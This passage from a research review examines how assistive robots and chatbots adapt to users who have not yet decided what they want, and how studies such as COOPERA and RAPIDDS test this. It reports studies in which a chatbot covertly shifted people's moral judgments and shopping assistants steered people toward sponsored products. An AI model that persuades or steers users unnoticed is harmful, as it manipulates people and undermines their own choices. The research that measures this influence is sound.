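Participants' gaze and comments showed signs that the robot influenced them. When it moved towards the least favourite bin, their gaze became much less predictive of their eventual choice and then recovered, which suggests that some of them reconsidered. One participant wrote, "I felt like the robot 'wanted' me to choose the middle bin", and deliberately picked a different one. Another briefly considered switching after the robot moved to the sweets they already wanted, so a robot could put someone off a choice by predicting it correctly.

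The study was a weak test of whether robots change people's decisions, because the robot often failed to predict which bin they were leaning towards. In an earlier trial without movement, its predictions were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and in the group whose robot stayed still they were no better than chance. A better model that the researchers trained afterwards was correct about 90% of the time, but only in the last second and a half before people chose. Before that, many seemed to be going back and forth between two bins, as one would expect if they were still forming a preference.

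Newman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which moving robots led about two-thirds of 15 people to change what they had set out to do in a room, though the effect weakened as people got used to the robots. Some researchers treat such influence as a benefit. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports that a robot's visual cues made handovers more efficient and satisfying, and attributes this partly to the cues "shaping human intention".

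### Conversations that change what people favour

More recent experiments have studied chatbots, which can influence people through what they say. Rahman and colleagues had 200 adults write advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing about one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text that summarised the considerations.

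Compared with those who read the text, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.31–0.43 points on a 1-to-6 questionnaire scale. It had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The result fits the view that lasting values are stable, but suggests that the values guiding a particular decision can shift, even if the assistant is meant not to influence them. A robot that learned someone's values during such a conversation could mistake a temporary effect of its own questions for a lasting preference.

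The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and others with a control chatbot. Only the persuasive chatbot changed their judgments, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and rated the two chatbots as equally convincing.

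A household robot might also influence preferences gradually, through daily use. Participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers compared whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues before and after this period. They report that emotional support from ChatGPT shifted these preferences even when people hadn't chosen it.

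Companies that run commercial assistants have a reason to steer people on purpose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A persuasive shopping assistant made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did, but they weren't significantly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal the steering if they are content with the choice, as the woman who ends up enjoying her oatmeal would be.

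### Options, questions and delays

Offering several options gives an undecided person something to react to, which helped the simulated users in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the robot still chooses which options to list. If it names only the breakfasts it makes well, it can steer the woman toward them without praising any. It could reduce this effect by suggesting quite different dishes, including some that are hard for it to make, and changing their order from day to day, though she might still never think of a dish that isn't on the list.

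Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that a fixed list might influence her less than a conversation that adapts to her replies. But every participant read or heard something from an AI system, so the experiment can't rule out that the fixed text influenced people too.

Asking before acting keeps the robot from imposing its guess, but the wording of the question can affect the answer. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they tend to give more weight to whatever seems most important. If a robot asks the woman to choose between a healthy breakfast and a quick one,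 health may count for more than if it asks how long she would wait for the healthy one.

A robot's choice of questions may also influence the user's preferences. *Selective Elicitation* treats this choice as a possible way to exert commercial influence, although its tests used synthetic shoppers instead of people. A kitchen robot that asked only about oatmeal toppings would lead the conversation towards oatmeal, even if it acted on the answers honestly.

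Because a user's answers depend on how the robot asks, it could ask her to choose between two breakfasts and later ask how much she would like each one. If the answers conflicted, it could treat her preference as unsettled and offer help that suits both breakfasts. She would have to answer an extra question, and matching answers wouldn't prove that she had a firm preference before the robot asked.

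Delaying irreversible steps gives her time to reconsider and keeps other breakfasts available. This should help most when the robot's influence is brief, like the shift that faded by the next dilemma in Rahman and colleagues' study. It would help less against the kind of persuasion that still had an effect two weeks later.

People may also dislike a robot that holds back. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a tower of coloured blocks from memory. The robot's help made them slower, but 67% preferred the version that brought blocks and pointed out mistakes without being asked. However, in *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs in an escape room succeeded slightly more often with a robot that spoke only when they addressed it, although the researchers report this only as a descriptive difference.

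A robot that waits for the user to decide can still influence her choice. If it has already put the yoghurt on the counter, a parfait is the easiest breakfast to start, however long the robot waits.

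## How adaptation to unsettled users is tested

To find out whether a robot helps undecided people or merely steers them, researchers need tests in which users can form a goal while the robot is working. Most experiments on assistance fix the user's goal beforehand, but a few recent designs give the user more freedom.

### A household with new intentions every hour

*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Ma and colleagues who built GOOD) used a language model to simulate the residents of a home. Each resident has a written profile and scores on five standard personality traits, such as openness and extroversion. At the start of every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, the model chooses an intention that suits the resident's personality, the time of day and what she has already done. It might choose "leisure", then break this down into tasks such as watching TV on the sofa.

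The robot isn't told what the resident intends, so it watches her do the first task and tries to help with the rest. In the easier version, each intention has three tasks that involve moving an object, and the robot also gets a written description of the first. The harder version has five tasks and no description, and the robot can offer any object, such as a toothbrush when she stands at the bathroom mirror. At the end of the day, the resident tells the robot which of its attempts were useful and why, and it retrains before the next day.

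The robot explicitly estimates the resident's intention. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, proposes five possible intentions, and a trained classifier accepts or rejects each one. The vision-language model then proposes tasks for the accepted intentions, and a second classifier filters these tasks. Both classifiers also use a profile of the resident's personality and habits, which the robot infers from her past behaviour.

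The researchers tested the robot in four settings. It spent five days with one resident, either in a single home or in a different home each day. It also spent nine days with three residents who took turns, in either one home or three. The table gives average success on the last day, based on the F1 score. In the last two rows, real people replace the simulated residents.

| Version of the test | One person, one home | One person, five homes | Three people, one home | Three people, three homes |
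|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| No inference of traits | 0.481 | 0.443 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| No use of earlier intentions and tasks | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.299 |
| Different vision-language model | 0.487 | 0.424 | 0.362 | 0.310 |
| Full system, real people's recorded routines | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Full system, real people taking part | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |

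Without trait inference, success fell from 0.344 to 0.206 in the hardest setting but only from 0.505 to 0.481 with one person in one home. The robot therefore seems to have needed the profile mainly to tell the three residents apart, and telling it who was in the room might have recovered some of the loss. The simulated residents also differed from one another more than people usually do, with an average standard deviation in trait scores of 0.94 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7–0.9 in real populations. This extra variation would make a personality profile look more useful than it would be in an ordinary household.

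The scoring is fairly generous. If the resident's task is to put a mustard bottle on a desk, the test records it as putting food on a table, so the robot would also succeed by putting an apple on the dining table. This suits a user who would accept several things, but a success doesn't show that the robot knew what the resident wanted.

### Whether the robot needs to infer intentions

One baseline predicted the resident's tasks directly, without inferring intentions. It improved moderately over the day but remained behind the full system. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because intentions depend on one another more strongly than tasks do. For example, after a hard workout at eleven, a resident is likely to start making lunch at noon.

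This is evidence for an explicit goal representation, but the simulation favours robots that have one. The language model that plays the resident always generates an intention first and then derives the tasks from it, so a robot that reasons in the same order already matches how the behaviour was produced. BLR-HAC had a similar advantage with its simulated users. Only the full system was tested with real people, so those results can't show whether skipping intentions would have worked just as well.

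The simulated resident also can't be undecided. Her three o'clock intention doesn't exist at nine in the morning, but the robot doesn't have to help until the model has generated it. The model then checks each attempt to help against the tasks it has already listed for that hour. If the robot offered her a jigsaw while she was planning to watch TV, she couldn't change her mind and choose the jigsaw. The model also generates her next intention without using the robot's suggestions.

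### Checking the simulation against people

The researchers checked in several ways whether the simulated residents behaved like people. In one study, 25 participants read a resident's profile and chose which of three descriptions matched her day. They chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This shows that the residents behave consistently with their profiles, though residents with unrealistically exaggerated traits could also pass this test.

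A stronger check used six people who recorded their own intentions for five days. The language model received each person's traits and generated intentions for the same period. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, these scored an average of 0.81 against the person's own record, compared with 0.52 when the researchers paired people with intentions generated for someone else. The robot did about as well with the recorded routines as with the simulated residents, although a language model still had to turn each recorded intention into tasks.

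Six people then took the resident's place, choosing intentions and objects themselves and typing them in. The robot did no worse with them, and the researchers found a likely reason when they talked to the participants afterwards. In a short session, people recalled what they normally did in a week instead of deciding what they felt like doing each hour, which made them more predictable than they had been at home. This test therefore removed much of the indecision that a real household would have.

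A simulated user can also respond to help for different reasons than a person would. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared real chatbot conversations with simulated continuations of them. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies after the assistant had challenged their opinion and in 8.2% after it had endorsed their opinion. One simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in both cases. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was correct, which made much less difference to real users. Other simulators came close to matching real users, so Huang recommends checking each one.

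A household simulator with the same fault would accept help only if it matched its plan. A real person might resent a correct guess, as one participant in the sweets experiment nearly did, or go along with a wrong one. The choice of simulator could also hide differences between users. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were more polite than people, asked more questions, and were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

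### Studies in which the researchers chose the target

Studies with real participants avoid these problems, but the researchers usually decide what everyone makes. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), 14 people worked with a robot arm to assemble two tangram figures, a person and a tree, from 14 coloured pieces. A screen showed the finished figures throughout, and participants could choose only how to divide the work. They had to state at least one preference before starting, such as "Work on the man, I work on the tree", and could add another partway through.

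The robot chooses its next piece by multiplying several costs:

c_i = c_i(available) × c_i(preference) × c_i(distance)

The robot takes the piece with the lowest cost above zero. The first factor in the cost is 0 if someone has already placed the piece or the robot can't place it yet, and 1 otherwise. A language model sets the preference factor to 0.01 for pieces the person wants the robot to place, 100 for those she wants to place herself, and 1 for the rest. The distance factor is lower for pieces farther from her hand.

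Suppose a blue piece has a distance factor of 0.5 and a red piece, closer to the user, has a factor of 1. If she states no preference, the robot takes the blue piece. If she asks for the red one, its cost falls to 0.01 and the robot takes it instead. If she changes her mind while the robot is moving, the robot applies the new request only when it next chooses a piece.

Each participant also did the task with a system that assigned pieces to both partners and took no requests. With the first system, people found the robot more predictable and felt less forced and less frustrated. They also finished sooner and spent less time idle. Twelve preferred the first system, one preferred the assigned roles, and one had no preference.

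It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the robot following requests. Participants could also place any piece they liked, which the other system didn't allow. They placed an average of 8.7 pieces instead of the seven assigned to them, so they may have finished sooner partly because they did more of the work. Merlo and colleagues sorted the requests by what they referred to, such as a colour or a whole figure, but not by when people made them. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the robot adapted when people changed their minds.

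Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested RAPIDDS, a system that learns a partner's habits over repeated rounds. The participant unscrewed a vice and secured a workpiece in it while a robot arm mixed paint from two trays, and then either the participant or the robot painted the piece. The robot had to decide which tray to visit first before it could see which hand the participant would use to secure the piece. If it guessed wrong, its arm could get in the participant's way.

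Before each round, RAPIDDS looks for the plan that minimises

z_t + γz_s + λz_d

Here z_t is the time needed to finish, z_s measures how close the robot is likely to come to the person, and z_d is higher when the same partner keeps doing the same tasks. The weight λ makes the robot try different divisions of work early on, so that it can learn how the person does each task. The weight γ determines how careful the robot is before it has learned the person's habits. In demonstrations with a low γ, the robot guessed an order and risked getting in the way. With a higher γ, it took a longer path around the person, and with a very high γ, it stayed still while she secured the piece.

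In the user study, 32 people did seven rounds with each of four systems, which learned where people moved, how fast they worked, both, or neither. Learning where people moved significantly reduced the closeness cost from the first round to the last three, and learning their speed significantly reduced the time cost. Participants ranked the systems that learned their movements higher and said these systems got in the way less. Cuellar and colleagues report no similar preference for the systems that learned their speed.

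The researchers set the goal in this study and trained people in the habits the robot had to learn. Participants practised securing the piece with either the left or right hand and painting either slowly or quickly, with half assigned to each option. The training gave the researchers a known answer to check the robot's estimate against and kept each person's behaviour steady, as RAPIDDS requires. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or the robot's own actions could change how people behave.

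In the brick-tower study by Arreghini and colleagues, 18 participants saw a pattern of seven colours for 30 seconds and then had to build it from memory. They did this alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with one that helped unprompted. One of the four bricks for each layer was on the far side of the table, so people had to get up for it unless the robot brought it. Participants thought the robot was acting by itself, but an operator who knew the pattern was controlling it. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the robot's operator knew the goal and the person might have forgotten it.

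When the robot helped on request, 88% of participants asked it to fetch a brick at least five times, and half asked for a colour reminder at least once. When it helped unprompted, only one person asked for anything. Participants found the task less physically demanding with unprompted help than when working alone, and 78% considered unprompted help the most useful. The 28% who preferred help on request wanted more control.

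Participants judged their own accuracy poorly. When they worked alone, they estimated that they had made 12 errors in total but had made six. When they could ask for help, they estimated six errors but had made ten. Each version of the task used a different colour pattern, which was the same for all participants, so a harder pattern could explain some of the difference in errors and could also have affected how people rated the robot.

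### People who decided what to make

In a few studies, participants started without a clear goal. Of these, *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an ordinary household task. Twenty people assembled a wooden birdhouse and then painted it however they liked, while a mobile robot brought tools and paints and took them away. Participants kept the birdhouse, so they had a reason to care how it looked.

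All 20 participants worked out their design during the session. One remembered halfway through that small birds would feed there, and switched to duller colours that wouldn't attract predators. The robot only delivered objects, but nine participants said the order in which it delivered the paints had inspired or influenced their design. The other eleven said the order hadn't, because they knew from an instruction sheet which colours were coming.

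Five participants felt pressure to hurry when the robot waited beside them, so the person secretly operating it from the next room tried to keep it across the room during longer waits. A robot waiting for a user to decide might do the same, since standing next to her with the next item could rush her decision.

Tian and colleagues measured people's experience with questionnaires and interviews. They had no group that painted alone, and they didn't record when each participant settled on a design. The operator adapted when and where the robot handed things over, but the robot had no estimate of the design.

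In *Artists' Views on Robotics Involvement in Painting Productions*, Cocchella, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2025) gave people even more freedom, requiring only that their paintings be abstract. Eight professional artists each painted in three sessions with another artist and then three with a robot arm. The artists could tell the robot to start or pause, but otherwise it followed a pre-generated sequence of 330 strokes based on circles, squares or triangles. Every artist got the same strokes, whatever they had painted.

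In interviews, the artists described working with another person as intuitive and like a dialogue. They found the sessions with the robot more playful and reflective, and said its limitations had prompted them to try new strategies. A partner that didn't adapt could therefore still influence how people worked. Since the robot sessions always came second, some of the difference may be due to practice.

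Researchers could use people's conversation during a shared task to estimate when they settled on a goal, without interrupting them to ask. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025) describes pairs of people who talked throughout a shared drawing and began by negotiating what to draw and how.

Kim and colleagues also tested their writing assistants with 75 people, who chose a topic from a list and wrote a story, poem or essay. The participants rated the interaction every three turns. People using the assistant trained to help them discover what they wanted were already satisfied by the third turn, while satisfaction with the two untrained versions rose only later. A single rating at the end would have missed this difference. At the end, 84% gave the trained assistant at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for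 one instructed to help people discover what they wanted. With about 25 people in each group, the trained assistant's lead was roughly one person over the ordinary model and three over the instructed one.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these studies with the main experiments on the other assistants.

| Experiment | Who supplies the goal | When the goal can change | Whether the user reacts to the robot | What the researchers score |
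|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft house | Researchers | Never | Yes | Share of the house built, actions saved, ratings |
| Groceries and household tasks with GOOD | Researchers, in a written profile | Never | Yes, in conversation | Match with the profile, ratings |
| Cooking with BALI | Researchers, by random choice of recipe | Never | Yes, but always keeps to the recipe | Mistakes, goal accuracy |
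| Tidying with BLR-HAC | Simulated user's table of preferences | Once, between rounds | Yes, by correcting every mistake | Correct placements, recovery after a change |
| Household routines with GAP | A plan written for each day | Between days | Yes, by accepting, moving or undoing | Moves saved, F1 score |
| Lunar Lander | Researchers | Never | Yes | Successful landings, ratings |
| Radio assembly | Researchers | Never | Yes | Time, failures, ratings |
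| COOPERA | A language model | Every hour | Only through feedback at the end of the day | Match with the planned tasks |
| Tangram figures | Researchers | Never, but preferences about roles can | Yes | Ratings, workload, time, idle time |
| Painting with RAPIDDS | Researchers | Never | Yes | Closeness, time, ratings |
| Brick tower | Researchers | Never | Yes | Time, errors, ratings |
| Choosing sweets | Participants | Until they press the button | Yes | Final choice, gaze |
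| Birdhouse | Participants | At any time while painting | Yes | Ratings, interviews |
| Abstract painting | Participants | At any time | Yes | Interviews |
| Writing with a chatbot | Participants, after choosing a topic | At any time | Yes | Ratings, time |

People could form a goal during the task in only four of these designs, one of which used a chatbot. Of the other three, only the sweets experiment had a robot that acted on its own estimate of what the person wanted, and that estimate was often no better than chance. All the experiments with the most capable assistants gave people a goal.

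### What each score leaves out

Goal accuracy is the share of steps at which the robot correctly guesses the user's goal, so it is defined only while the user has one.

Suppose a robot guesses "parfait" at every step of a ten-step task. The user is undecided for the first five steps, while the robot puts yoghurt in front of her, and then she settles on a parfait. If the researchers judge every guess by what she finally made, the robot scores 100%, and they reward it for a choice it may have caused. It also scores 100% if they leave out the first five steps, which matter most here. If they count "undecided" as the right answer for those steps, it scores 50%. This seems the fairest score, but the researchers have to know when she made up her mind.

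Kim and colleagues score discovery instead, but their measure also needs an answer key. It counts the wishes that a simulated user has discovered, after excluding those that every model uncovered and those that none did. If every model uncovers at least the same four wishes, 14 come up with at least one model, and a particular model uncovers nine, its score is

(9 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 50%

The score depends on which other models are in the comparison. If a new model uncovered six more wishes, the first model's score would fall to 5/16, or 31%, even though its behavior had not changed. There is no list of wishes to count when the users are real people.

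Measuring the effort saved doesn't require the robot to guess anything, but it can count exploration as wasted effort. The woman might make 14 moves alone, four of them to take out foods and put them back. A robot that immediately serves oatmeal could reduce this to six, saving eight moves, but she might have looked through the fridge and found that she wanted a smoothie. Patel and Chernova's formula for help includes the value of the goals a person completes, which could account for this loss, but their simulated users' goals never changed.

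To measure recovery after a change, researchers need to know when the change happened. In the test of BLR-HAC, researchers swapped the simulated user's preferences at a fixed point, so they could see accuracy fall and rise again. But a real person may waver for several minutes without having a second preference for the robot to learn. Clear reversals may also be rare. Kim and colleagues found a genuine change of preference in only four of their 75 conversations. At that rate, a study of 20 people would probably include about one.

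User ratings can be collected whether or not someone has a goal, and they can reveal problems that other measures miss, such as feeling pressured by a waiting robot. But people can be satisfied for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot adapted. Most participants in the brick-tower study preferred the robot even though it slowed them down, and some overestimated their own errors while others underestimated them. Ratings also can't show what a person would have made without the robot.

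### A test without a target

A better test could combine parts of these studies. Participants would get a kitchen with ingredients for many different breakfasts and no recipe, and they would eat what they made. Researchers would randomly assign them to work alone, with a robot that adapts to them, or with a robot that offers random help.

The random robot should make as many offers as the adaptive one, at similar times, and choose each from items that would suit at least one breakfast. Otherwise people might prefer the adaptive robot only because the random one offered items unrelated to breakfast. Researchers could then measure the effect of adaptation by comparing the two robots, and the effect of having a robot at all by comparing the random robot with working alone. The artists' robot, with its fixed strokes, was close to this kind of control, but that study had no adaptive robot.

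Researchers would also need to measure commitment during the task. Every two minutes, a tone could prompt participants to rate from 0 to 10 how sure they were of what they were making, on a card the robot couldn't see. They wouldn't name the dish, because putting it into words might help settle the choice. The tone might also hurry people into a decision, so half of each group should work without it. If both halves finished at similar times and made a similar range of breakfasts, the tone probably had little effect.

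A person's behaviour could provide a second measure. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task that measures how strongly people and language models persist with a goal when better alternatives are available. In the kitchen, an experimenter could offer fresh waffles halfway through. Someone who immediately abandoned her yoghurt was probably less committed to a parfait than someone who carried on. But the offer would change the task, so it would have to be made in a separate session or to only some participants.

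With these measurements, researchers could count how often the robot took a step that was hard to undo while the person was still unsure. If she marked 3 in minute four and the robot poured milk over the cereal in minute five, the pour would count as premature, even if she later ate the cereal happily. Researchers could also record who first introduced each part of the breakfast. Ram and colleagues found that current systems rarely track which parts of a shared plan came from the user and which from the system.

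To estimate the robot's influence on what people made, researchers could compare the range of breakfasts in two groups:

D = ½ Σ |p_robot(b) − p_alone(b)|

Here p(b) is the share of people in a group who made breakfast b. Suppose 40% of people working alone made a parfait, 30% a smoothie and 30% oatmeal, and with the robot the shares were 60%, 25% and 15%. D is then ½(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20. If the groups are large enough to be representative, at least a fifth of people made something different because of the robot. The true share could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

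D doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A robot that showed people a breakfast they hadn't thought of might raise D as much as one that pushed whatever it made best. Researchers could ask participants a week later whether they would make the same thing again, then let them choose freely in the same kitchen without a robot. If people went back to what the first group had made, the robot's effect was probably temporary.

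The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. The sweets experiment had 33 people in each group. Researchers would need about 450 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it found (42% vs. 33%) at the usual significance level. Few laboratories could run that many sessions with a physical robot. Differences in how soon people commit, or in how often the robot acts too early, might be detectable with fewer participants, because each session would provide several measurements.

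Some of the groundwork could use recordings of the birdhouse sessions, which Tian and colleagues have made available to other researchers. Independent observers could watch the painting stage and mark when each participant seemed to settle on a design. If the observers agreed, researchers could measure commitment from video without interrupting participants to ask.
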